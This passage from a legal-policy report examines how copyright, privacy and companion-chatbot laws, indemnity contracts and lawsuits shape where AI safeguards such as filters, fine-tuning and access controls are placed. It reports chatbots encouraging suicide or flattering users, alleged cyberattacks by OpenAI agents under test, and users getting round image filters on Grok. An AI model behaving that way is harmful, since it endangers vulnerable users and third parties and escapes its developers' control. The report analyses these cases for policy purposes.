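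Szpunar's test appears to favour providers with good filters, but it concerns articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering, not text stored in its weights. Cleaning the training data would not affect retrieved articles. The provider could respect publishers' paywalls and stop the chatbot from repeating an article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original. Szpunar also considers that the mining exception generally permits training, but regards the questions the Hungarian court referred about training as hypothetical. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes some of the views on those questions as provisional. The Court of Justice could therefore adopt the proposal without settling whether a memorised song is a copy.

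American courts have given filters a larger role. They mainly ask whether training is "fair use", which depends partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, as Kochetkov (2026) notes in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*. The judge observed that Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and that the authors suing Anthropic would have had a different case otherwise. The filter thus helped Anthropic defend its training. The Munich court relied on the same point to distinguish Suno's case from Anthropic's, because Suno's training material did resurface.

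*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than a hundred American lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases, but he and Cooper call this outcome unsatisfying as policy. *The Files are in the Computer* (Grimmelmann, 2024), an earlier paper that Cooper co-wrote, treats any model that has memorised a work as a copy of it. If courts do rely on ease of extraction, a model might not count as a copy while it is hosted behind a strong filter, but the same weights might count as one after release.

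### The copyright chapter of the EU Code

The copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice covers both training data and model output. Companies that sign it promise not to bypass paywalls and similar barriers when they collect data from the web, to exclude websites known for piracy, and to respect machine-readable requests not to use a site's content. They also commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way.

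That second commitment applies whether the company builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another firm. A model provider therefore cannot rely entirely on a customer's output filter, but it can choose where to put its own safeguards. Removing duplicates from the training data, training the model to refuse requests for lyrics, or running a filter on its API could all qualify. Unlike Measure 5.1 in the safety chapter, the copyright chapter does not expressly require safeguards to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

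The company must also prohibit infringing uses in its terms. A provider that releases a model under an open-source licence only has to warn users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited, because a ban in the licence could stop it from counting as open-source. The commitment to technical safeguards has no similar exception. For an open-weight model, those safeguards would have to be in the training data or the fine-tuning.

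The Code gives signatories limited protection in court. Suno argued that complying with the AI Act could justify its use of the songs, but the Munich judges replied that copyright law was a separate matter. They cited the Code's statement that following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". A provider could therefore install a filter that satisfies the AI Office and still lose to GEMA over what its model has memorised.

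### Microsoft's conditions for legal cover

Contracts can specify layers far more precisely than any of these rulings. In its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims over what its AI services produce. When Microsoft extended the promise to Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for selling access to OpenAI's models, it said customers were worried about their liability. It also required customers to put safeguards in place themselves in order to be covered.

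Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions. As of April 2026, a customer building a text or code product on Azure OpenAI had to take the following measures.

| Measure | What the customer must do | Products affected |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tell the model to prevent copyright infringement in its output | All |
| Testing | Test for other people's content, deal with any significant continuing reproduction, and keep a report | All |
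| Filter for protected text | Set it to block | Journalism, writing assistance and other open text generation |
| Filter for protected code | Set it to block, or to show the source and then follow the cited licence | Code generation |
| Filter for jailbreaks | Set it to block | Open text and code generation |

Suppose a newspaper uses Azure OpenAI to build a writing assistant. Before launch, it adds the instruction on copyright to the system prompt. Microsoft provides sample wording, and its *Content risk mitigation strategies with Azure AI* applies that wording to requests for material such as books, lyrics, recipes and news articles. The newspaper then tests the assistant, fixes any serious copying it finds, files the report and sets both text filters to block.

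A year later, a publisher sues over a paragraph the assistant produced. The newspaper asks Microsoft to take over its defence, and must show that the product that delivered the paragraph met every requirement and hand over the test report. If it does both and the claim is otherwise covered, Microsoft defends the case and pays any resulting judgment. If an employee had switched off the filter for protected text to stop it interrupting journalists, the newspaper could have to pay for the case itself.

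No law requires the newspaper to keep that filter on, but the contract makes switching it off expensive. The contract's conditions apply to the layers that the newspaper controls. Microsoft does not apply them to its own Copilot products with fixed safety systems, because customers cannot change those settings. Microsoft's contract also requires a system prompt, which neither China's standard nor Measure 5.1 does.

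Azure customers can choose an asynchronous filter, which lets text reach the user while the check is still running. This makes the product feel faster but exposes the customer to some legal risk. Since May 2024, the commitment has not covered protected text that the filter flags too late, although the customer can keep its cover for code by complying with the licence the filter cites.

Calabresi's principle reasonably explains the arrangement. Microsoft can build one filter for all its customers, and each customer can easily switch it on and test its own product. Promising to pay also gives Microsoft a reason to make the filter work. Enforcement is the weak point because Microsoft asks for proof only when a customer makes a claim. A small firm that doesn't expect a lawsuit may ignore the list, and another may discover a missing setting only when it needs the cover.

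Microsoft can also change the conditions without new legislation. Existing customers normally have six months to adopt a new measure after Microsoft publishes it. The company currently has no additional requirements for image products, but it could require a filter for those too.

The cover extends only to intellectual property, so it would not help a hospital whose chatbot told a patient a fatal dose. But its conditions could still make that chatbot safer. If the product counts as open text generation, the hospital has to block jailbreaks to keep the cover, and the same filter may stop a patient from getting around the model's refusal to discuss doses.

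### Other companies' indemnities

OpenAI and Google attach looser conditions to similar promises. OpenAI's terms for business customers exclude claims over an output if the customer disabled, ignored or did not use the relevant filtering or safety features, or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Google Cloud excludes customers who ignore or disable the filters, source citations and instructions it provides. It separately covers claims about its own training data, which customers cannot prevent.

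Microsoft's list is clearer about what customers have to do. Under the other two contracts, a customer might later have to argue about whether a feature was relevant or whether the customer ignored an instruction. All three contracts still give customers an incentive to leave the provider's filters on.

These promises date from 2023, two years before the Munich and London rulings, so the rulings cannot have caused them. The threat of liability is a much better explanation, because Microsoft said it was responding to customers' legal worries and made the cover depend on measures against that risk. The contracts probably affect whether customers keep filters switched on more than whether providers build them, because a provider would want a filter for protected text on its own products anyway.

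A hospital that downloads an open-weight model usually gets no such promise. The licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, disclaims most liability. The hospital may still install a filter because it fears being sued, but it has no legal protection to lose if it doesn't.

### Anthropic's agreement with music publishers

A court can make it harder for a company to remove a filter it already uses. Universal Music, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained its Claude models on their song lyrics and that Claude reproduced them. They asked for an early order covering both the training and the outputs. The two sides settled the part of that request about outputs, and a federal judge in California approved their agreement in January 2025.

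Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and to apply consistent ones to the inputs and outputs of its future models and products. It may change how the guardrails work as long as it does not materially weaken them. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate. Anthropic did not admit infringement.

The agreement turned Anthropic's existing voluntary guardrails into a commitment that the company could not quietly drop when it released its next model, but it kept them at the same layer. It also did not restrict the training data. In March 2025 the judge refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued, so the only restriction in force at that point was on inputs and outputs.

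A company that had published its model's weights could promise such guardrails only for its own products.

### Personal data and the names ChatGPT would not print

Privacy regulators have also argued over whether a model contains its training material. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data. On this view, people can demand corrections to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model itself, so a provider could satisfy many complaints with a filter.

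The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a stricter position that December, concluding that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators can treat it as anonymous only if they are satisfied that the likelihood of extracting people's data from the model, or of obtaining it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Filters may help with ordinary queries, but they do little against someone who has the model's weights. The Board also said that regulators could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model, which would cost much more than blocking a name.

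OpenAI's handling of certain names shows how a company may respond to complaints while the law remains unsettled. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with a handful of other names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor against whom it had invented a sexual harassment allegation. The name of Guido Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, also triggered the error.

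Users reported that OpenAI's API still produced the names. If so, the block was a filter in the ChatGPT app rather than a change to the model. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed that block. It did not give a specific legal reason for each of the other blocks. Given Hood's and Turley's complaints, defamation is a likely reason for theirs. Scorza's job suggests a privacy request but does not prove one.

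The filter was easy to add but crude, because it also blocked answers about anyone else with the same name. Its absence from the API matters more for legal responsibility. A developer that built a product on the API would have received a model that could still repeat the false claim about Hood, without the filter that OpenAI used to protect itself.

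## Companion chatbots in the United States

US state laws on companion chatbots apply to the finished app, as does OpenAI's filter for certain names. They place duties on the company that offers a chatbot to the public, and apparently none on a company that only supplies the model.

A companion chatbot is one that people talk to for company or emotional support. Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters, is made for this, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that some people treat as a confidant. Families have sued the companies behind both apps over children's suicides. Laws on companion chatbots came at almost the same time as the lawsuits, so it is hard to tell which changed the products.

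### Who counts as an operator

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, places its duties on an "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots that only handle customer service or technical help, video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health, and simple voice assistants. CalMatters (2025) gives ChatGPT as an example of a covered chatbot. A hospital's chatbot for questions about medicines would probably fall outside the law, unless it also offered patients companionship.

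Under SB 243, a company can be an operator without having trained the model. If an app company rents a model through an API, the app company is the operator, and the law gives the model provider no duties. China's Interim Measures, by contrast, can also cover a firm that offers its model through an API.

New York's first AI companion law took effect in November 2025 and applies to anyone who operates or provides an AI companion for a user. Its wording might cover a model provider, but the reference to a user suggests it means a firm that deals with the public.

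### What the 2025 laws require

*Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) contains the rule on suicidal users, and *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) contains the rule on disclosure. The table compares these rules with SB 243.

| Subject | California (SB 243) | New York (2025 law) | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users | Maintain a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm; refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address such thoughts; refer users to crisis services | Input filter; in California also fine-tuning, system prompt or output filter |
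| Disclosure | Tell users the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled | Tell every user at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | The app's interface |
| Known minors | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; remind them every three hours to take a break; take reasonable measures against sexual images and direct sexual suggestions | No separate rule | Interface for the notices; fine-tuning or filters for sexual content |
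| Reporting | Publish the protocol; report every year from July 2027 | None | None |

A timer in the app can display the notices whatever the model does, so they do not belong to any of the five layers. The rules on suicide do affect the layers. New York's rule concerns what the user writes, so a classifier that detects suicidal messages and opens a pop-up with a helpline number would largely satisfy it. California's also concerns what the chatbot writes. If a user says that they want to die and asks for the dangerous dose of a sedative, an operator in California needs a way to stop the chatbot from stating the dose, as well as a way to refer the user to help.

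SB 243's reporting rule may favour filters. Operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued in the previous year, and a pop-up is easier to identify and count than a sentence in which the model itself suggests calling a helpline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to monitor conversations to comply, and may store sensitive information about users' mental health as a result.

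The two states also enforce their laws differently. New York's attorney general enforces its law, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention programmes, according to WSHU (2025). California lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. James Steyer, head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, nevertheless called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

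Steyer's side had instead wanted the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), which would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. The test was what the chatbot could do, and a written protocol would not have satisfied it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it might amount to a ban on minors using these products.

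### Stricter rules for minors in 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. From July 2027, operators that allow users under 18 must by default turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit a child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators can meet all of these requirements in the app without changing the model.

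Other parts of SB 1119 are harder to meet that way. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing fourteen things with a child, such as claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance or praising the child excessively. A filter could catch a claim to be conscious, but excessive praise depends on tone over many messages. As with GPT-4o's flattery, the lasting fix is probably training. This duty therefore pushes operators towards safety fine-tuning, although a careful system prompt might count as a reasonable measure.

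The list might not fully cover the dose question. The chatbot must not encourage a child to harm themselves or take narcotics, and it must not try to treat the child's health unless it is a regulated medical device. Stating the dangerous dose of a sedative might not break either rule.

SB 1119 also requires operators to assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and then to take measures that reasonably reduce the risks they find. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors (CalMatters, 2026). Lawmakers dropped that general duty, under which compliance would have depended more on results. Independent audits begin by 2029, but operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

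Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is looser than that, since when the threat is credible and imminent, the operator may notify a parent who has a linked account or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

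SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's rules for known minors. Most California laws take effect the January after the governor signs them, so the old rules seem to lapse six months before most of their replacements begin.

New York's 2026 law will apply from 1 January 2027. It prohibits twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm, and requires operators to offer several ways of checking age, at least one of them without government identification (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Violations can cost up to $25,000 (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026), and a court could also shut down the chatbot or order the company to destroy data (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

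The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that earlier state laws require a safety mechanism or reasonable measures, while this one prohibits the features outright. Trained refusals alone may be too unreliable to ensure compliance, as under China's strict duty. An operator therefore has reason to add output filters, or to exclude minors altogether so that it does not have to control what the model writes to them.

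MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes the state's 2026 session as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how people use AI. Wang and colleagues would probably support this shift, but an operator that rents its model may be unable to retrain it.

### Garcia and Raine

Lawsuits can reach companies that these statutes don't cover. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, along with its two founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with the app's characters.

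Garcia's case against Google treated it as a supplier. Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots at Google before leaving to start the company, and in August 2024 Google rehired them and licensed the company's technology. Garcia argued that Google had contributed a defective component, the language model, and had helped the company despite knowing the risks. Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's model or app.

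In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. She treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design flaws, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling means only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true.

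The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. No court will now decide whether the companies were liable in those cases. The settlement also left open when a company that supplies a model, or the technology behind it, is responsible for a death linked to another company's app.

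The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged their 16-year-old son from seeking help and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. If that is right, the screening of user messages worked, but OpenAI had not set it up to trigger any response.

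OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article reports the settlement in Garcia but no ruling or settlement in Raine. It also lists seven more suits that families and users filed against OpenAI on a single day in November 2025. According to Levy, eight states also sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection laws.

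### Whether the claims reach the model or the app

Both families claimed that the chatbot was defectively designed and that the company was negligent. A design-defect claim concerns the finished product, and the family usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. That design could equally be a better-trained model, an age check, or a rule that ends a dangerous conversation. A supplier such as Google can be held liable only if its component was defective or it helped build the defect into the product.

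In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company's conduct showed reasonable care. That conduct can include training, testing and releasing a model as well as running an app, so a plaintiff can bring a negligence claim against a model provider, an operator or both.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI companies liable. Negligence is the only kind of liability that clearly applies to them already, since state courts have not settled whether software is a product. It also covers cases without a commercial product, such as models used internally, stolen weights, and many open-source releases.

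Ramakrishnan identifies two obstacles to negligence claims. First, the law usually gives no remedy for purely emotional or financial harm, so a child who is severely distressed by a sexualised conversation but not physically injured might have no claim. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to cover such harm. Second, families may struggle to prove what a company did wrong during training. Ramakrishnan would let a case go to a jury on evidence of a clear malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide.

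SB 1119 partly deals with emotional harm by letting children sue over serious distress, but they can sue only operators. The malfunction rule would also apply to model providers. It would not push them to put safeguards at any particular layer, because the family would no longer have to explain which safeguard had failed.

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, are more doubtful that such claims can succeed. American courts have rarely held publishers liable for dangerous information. One court rejected a claim against the publisher of an encyclopedia that wrongly showed a deadly mushroom as edible. When speech has led to a death, courts often require proof of what the defendant knew. A company may know that its model sometimes encourages self-harm without knowing about the conversation in question. Causation can also be hard to prove in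 suicide cases, because defendants can blame the victim's mental health.

A model provider has a further defence when somebody else has altered its model. Henderson and colleagues think that the more a third party changes the system, through elaborate prompts or fine-tuning, the more sense it may make to hold that party liable. A family could still argue that the provider should have made the model harder to manipulate. The Nelson suit cites California's ban on the defence that the AI acted autonomously. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the ban applies to those who "develop, alter, or use" AI, so it covers every firm in the chain but does not determine which of them is liable.

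Henderson and colleagues also argue that liability could discourage safety fine-tuning. A company that trains its model not to encourage self-harm creates evidence that it knew the model might do so. Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for content that others provide, could have the same effect. A chatbot that quotes a harmful web page word for word may keep that protection, while one trained to write a safer answer in its own words may lose it. A company could respond by making its chatbot quote more, or by adding disclaimers instead of improving the model.

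Ramakrishnan also worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating and disclosing risks. OpenAI's behaviour after the Raine suit offers some evidence against both concerns. In October 2025 it retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to distress. It also published an estimate that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, even though this could help the families suing it. However, outsiders cannot see what the company chose not to investigate.

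### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

The table gives the main changes that the two companies announced for minors and users in distress.

| Date | Change | Layer | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI: less suggestive model behaviour for minors; notice after an hour of use | Safety fine-tuning or filters; interface | Same week as the Garcia suit |
| December 2024 | Character.AI: separate model for teenagers; stronger checks on inputs and outputs | Safety fine-tuning; filters | Days after a suit by two Texas families |
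| March 2025 | Character.AI: weekly activity reports for parents | Interface | Five months after the Garcia suit |
| August 2025 | OpenAI: reminders to take a break | Interface | Three weeks before the Raine suit |
| September 2025 | OpenAI: routing of sensitive chats to a reasoning model | Input filter; choice of model | Plan announced a week after the Raine suit |
| September 2025 | OpenAI: parental controls | Access controls; interface | A month after the Raine suit; two weeks before SB 243's signing |
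| October 2025 | OpenAI: retraining of the default model | Safety fine-tuning | After the Raine suit; ten days before SB 243's signing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI: end of open-ended chat for under-18s; age checks | Access controls | After SB 243's signing; before it took effect |
| January 2026 | OpenAI: age prediction | Access controls | Three weeks after SB 243 took effect, but announced in September 2025 |

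Routing is the least familiar of these measures. When a classifier detects signs of acute distress, ChatGPT passes the conversation to a slower model that reasons before it answers. The classifier works like an input filter but changes which model replies instead of blocking the message. OpenAI had admitted on the day of the Raine suit that its safety training could weaken during long conversations, so routing compensated for a known fault in the fine-tuning. The company then revised the fine-tuning too, and in its own test of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77 to 91 per cent.

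All but one of the changes came after a suit against the company that made them, sometimes within days. The Texas suit explains less than its date suggests, because Character.AI said it had spent the previous month developing the model for teenagers, though that work would still have come after Garcia's suit. Lawsuits also brought heavy press coverage, so the effect of the threat of damages is hard to separate from the effect of harm to the companies' reputations.

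The statutes explain less, since none of the changes arrived on a legal deadline or applied only in California or New York. Character.AI introduced its hourly notice about a year before SB 243 required one every three hours. SB 243 even gave companies a reason not to predict users' ages, because its stricter rules applied only to users whom the operator knew to be minors, and predicting ages may give a company that knowledge. SB 1119 removes this incentive by requiring operators either to determine users' ages or to give everyone most of the protections meant for children.

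A bill can also have an effect before it becomes law. SB 243 was before the legislature for most of 2025. The Answer Detroit reports that in September, California's attorney general told OpenAI of "serious concerns" about ChatGPT and young people, and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into several companies. Character.AI mentioned questions from regulators when it announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors. The day before, two US senators had proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. Sixteen days before the announcement, Newsom had vetoed AB 1064, which he feared would lead to much the same restriction that the company then adopted voluntarily.

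OpenAI later supported SB 1119, according to Lecher. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age prediction, which means much of the law would require its competitors to add features it already had.

### One company or two

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT and also runs the app, so it can meet an operator's duty at any layer. Its retraining of the model in October 2025 shows that changing the model itself can satisfy a law aimed at whoever runs the service. OpenAI's double role also rules out the free-riding in Laufer and colleagues' game, at least within ChatGPT.

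The operator and the model provider were separate companies in the case of Kumma, a talking teddy bear that FoloToy made and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that the bear had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual subjects. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy withdrew the toy. About a week later FoloToy put it back on sale, saying it had reviewed and strengthened its safety modules. OpenAI's measure was to control access, while FoloToy worked on safeguards around a model it could not retrain.

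This happened before SB 243 took effect. The law exempts voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, so it would probably cover a talking bear. FoloToy would then be the operator and would need a protocol on suicide and self-harm, while OpenAI would have no duty under SB 243 for the bear. SB 1119 requires operators to assess the risks of a substantial modification before release. This is difficult for firms like FoloToy because they may learn too late that their supplier has changed the model, or know too little about the change.

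A provider with its own popular app has less reason to neglect the customers who pay to use its model. OpenAI needs a well-trained model for ChatGPT anyway, and can sell the improvements through its API. But parental controls and age prediction are part of ChatGPT's account system, so an API customer like FoloToy has to build its own. Laufer and colleagues' game does not include providers that both supply their customers and compete with them.

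Character.AI trained its own models at first, but said in August 2024 that it would make more use of other companies' models and concentrate on further training and the product. An operator that uses open-weight models can still fine-tune them, which gives it more options than one that rents access through an API, but either can exclude minors.

### A suit against a developer with no deployer

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns models that were still in testing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case follows several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July. No customer had built a product on the models, so the state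 can hold only their developer responsible.

The companion laws would not apply to this conduct, because OpenAI was not offering anyone a companion. Product liability would fit poorly too, since Ramakrishnan doubts that it covers a company's internal use of a model. The safeguards would also differ from those in the Garcia and Raine cases, because age checks and helpline notices would not contain an agent under test. Instead of limiting who can use the model, OpenAI would need to restrict which computers and networks the agent can reach and monitor what it does there.

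The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety work. The company could address this allegation in future by changing its public statements, without altering safeguards at any layer.

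## Grok and the EU ban on sexual images made without consent

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was already in public use when it caused a scandal, unlike the OpenAI models in California's suit. xAI had bought the social network X in 2025, so one corporate group trained the model, ran the chatbot and hosted the pictures it made, and could have put safeguards at any of these layers. X announced its changes on known dates while several governments were threatening to act, which allows a before-and-after comparison.

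### What users could generate

In late 2025 and early 2026, an X user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to undress the person, and the altered picture would appear publicly in the thread. Researchers found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to Nolan (2026), in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Some showed children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 child abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that figure from a sample, and some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

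xAI had marketed a "spicy" mode for its image generator the previous summer, so it had chosen to allow more sexual content than its rivals. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Which laws reached Grok

Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people in the UK from illegal content (Ofcom, 2026). Two weeks later, the European Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. California's attorney general investigated xAI, the developer of Grok, and other countries blocked the chatbot or started inquiries (Channels TV, 2026).

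The British and European cases both treated Grok as a feature of a social network. This left a gap, because the Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in some circumstances, and Ofcom could not investigate images that people made in the separate Grok app. A company in X's position could therefore reduce its legal risk under that Act by keeping the images off the network, without making the model safer.

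The DSA depends heavily on the platform's own account of its risks. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. She argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026, and Ofcom was still publishing updates on its own investigation in October.

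### What X changed in January

| Date | Change | Where it applied | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Only paying subscribers could generate and edit images | X, but not the separate Grok app | Access controls |
| 14 January | Grok stopped editing photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis | The public Grok account on X, for all users worldwide | Probably filters |
| 14 January | Users could no longer generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing | Countries where such images are illegal, including the UK | Access by country, probably enforced with filters |

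Because of the paywall, X held payment details for anyone who made images on the network. But TechSpot pointed out that people could still use the separate app without paying, and that app did not post its images publicly.

The second set of measures was also incomplete. TechSpot reports that The Verge found free accounts in the UK could still undress real women in photos, although X said it had blocked this there. Reuters then had nine reporters submit photos of themselves and colleagues to the Grok chatbot. The chatbot produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month, even though Grok's public account on X had largely stopped posting them.

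That difference between the public account and the chatbot suggests that X had changed the software around the model. If xAI had retrained the model to refuse, the refusals should have appeared in both products, unless they ran on different models. X described its work only as "technological measures" in a statement quoted by DW, and neither company announced any retraining.

The block by country is unusually good evidence that a law caused a safety measure. It applied only where the images were illegal, and TechSpot reports that X linked the British block to the UK's offence of creating intimate deepfakes. Concern for its reputation alone would not explain why a company would block such images in London and permit them elsewhere. Parliament had passed the offence in 2025, but it came into force on 6 February 2026, three weeks after X's announcement, so X acted on a law that was about to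 apply. The worldwide block on the public account is harder to attribute to any one law, because bad publicity, the investigations and the threat of bans all gave X reason to act that week.

### What the EU prohibits

The EU's ban came after these changes, so it cannot have caused them. Grok had some influence on the ban, since Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes it as having drawn the most public attention to a problem that small "nudifier" apps had been causing for years. The European Parliament approved the ban in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The ban was part of the package that delayed the duties on high-risk systems, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

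*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two entries to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law gives someone a right to generate it, as it may for police work or safety testing.

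A firm that puts a system on the market can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system intended to make sexual images without consent, such as a nudifier app. The second is to offer a general image tool that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, when such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without "significant technical modification". The safeguards must reliably prevent the images, and the firm must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

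Grok in early January would probably have failed the second test, at least for images that showed nudity. However, the ban does not cover many of the pictures that started the scandal. The regulation's recitals, which explain its articles, exclude partly nude images of adults that reveal no intimate parts, so a picture of a woman in a bikini is generally outside the ban. X's block by country, which covers bikinis and underwear, is therefore wider than the EU ban would have required for adults. UK law, by contrast, counts some images of people in underwear as intimate.

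The rule for deployers, those who use a system, is narrower. They break it only by using the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. An advertising agency that uses a badly protected image generator for ordinary work does not break the rule, even if the tool should not be on sale or produces prohibited material by accident.

It is less clear whether the ban applies to a private person at home. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish digital rights group, Alexandersson (2026) says it does. But Article 5 now refers to use by a "deployer", a term that excludes personal use. Alexandersson also expects national criminal law to deal with most such cases, and it may be the only law that applies to them.

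### Which layers count as safeguards

The recitals list possible safeguards at every layer: data cleaning, refusal training, "safe prompt design", filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions, and ways to detect abuse and respond to complaints. "Safe prompt design" probably includes the system prompt.

None of these measures is compulsory. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, accounting for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A weak keyword list should therefore fail, but a company with a hosted model can rely on a strong filter and leave its training data alone. The recitals state that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. Article 5 mentions a system's training, but as one of the things that can make the prohibited images foreseeable.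 So a company can comply by training a model that cannot easily make them or by putting safeguards around one that can, and the second is usually cheaper.

Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but that users can get around the blocks. A regulator will have to decide how many successful attempts make an outcome "reproducible".

A product meant to make intimate images of real people is lawful if they agree, and under the recitals, its provider is expected to have a reliable way of collecting and proving their consent. This is a check on who may use a photo, which retraining cannot perform. Alexandersson objects that a tool can hardly determine whether the person in a picture has consented, and predicts that companies will block too much because the fines are so large.

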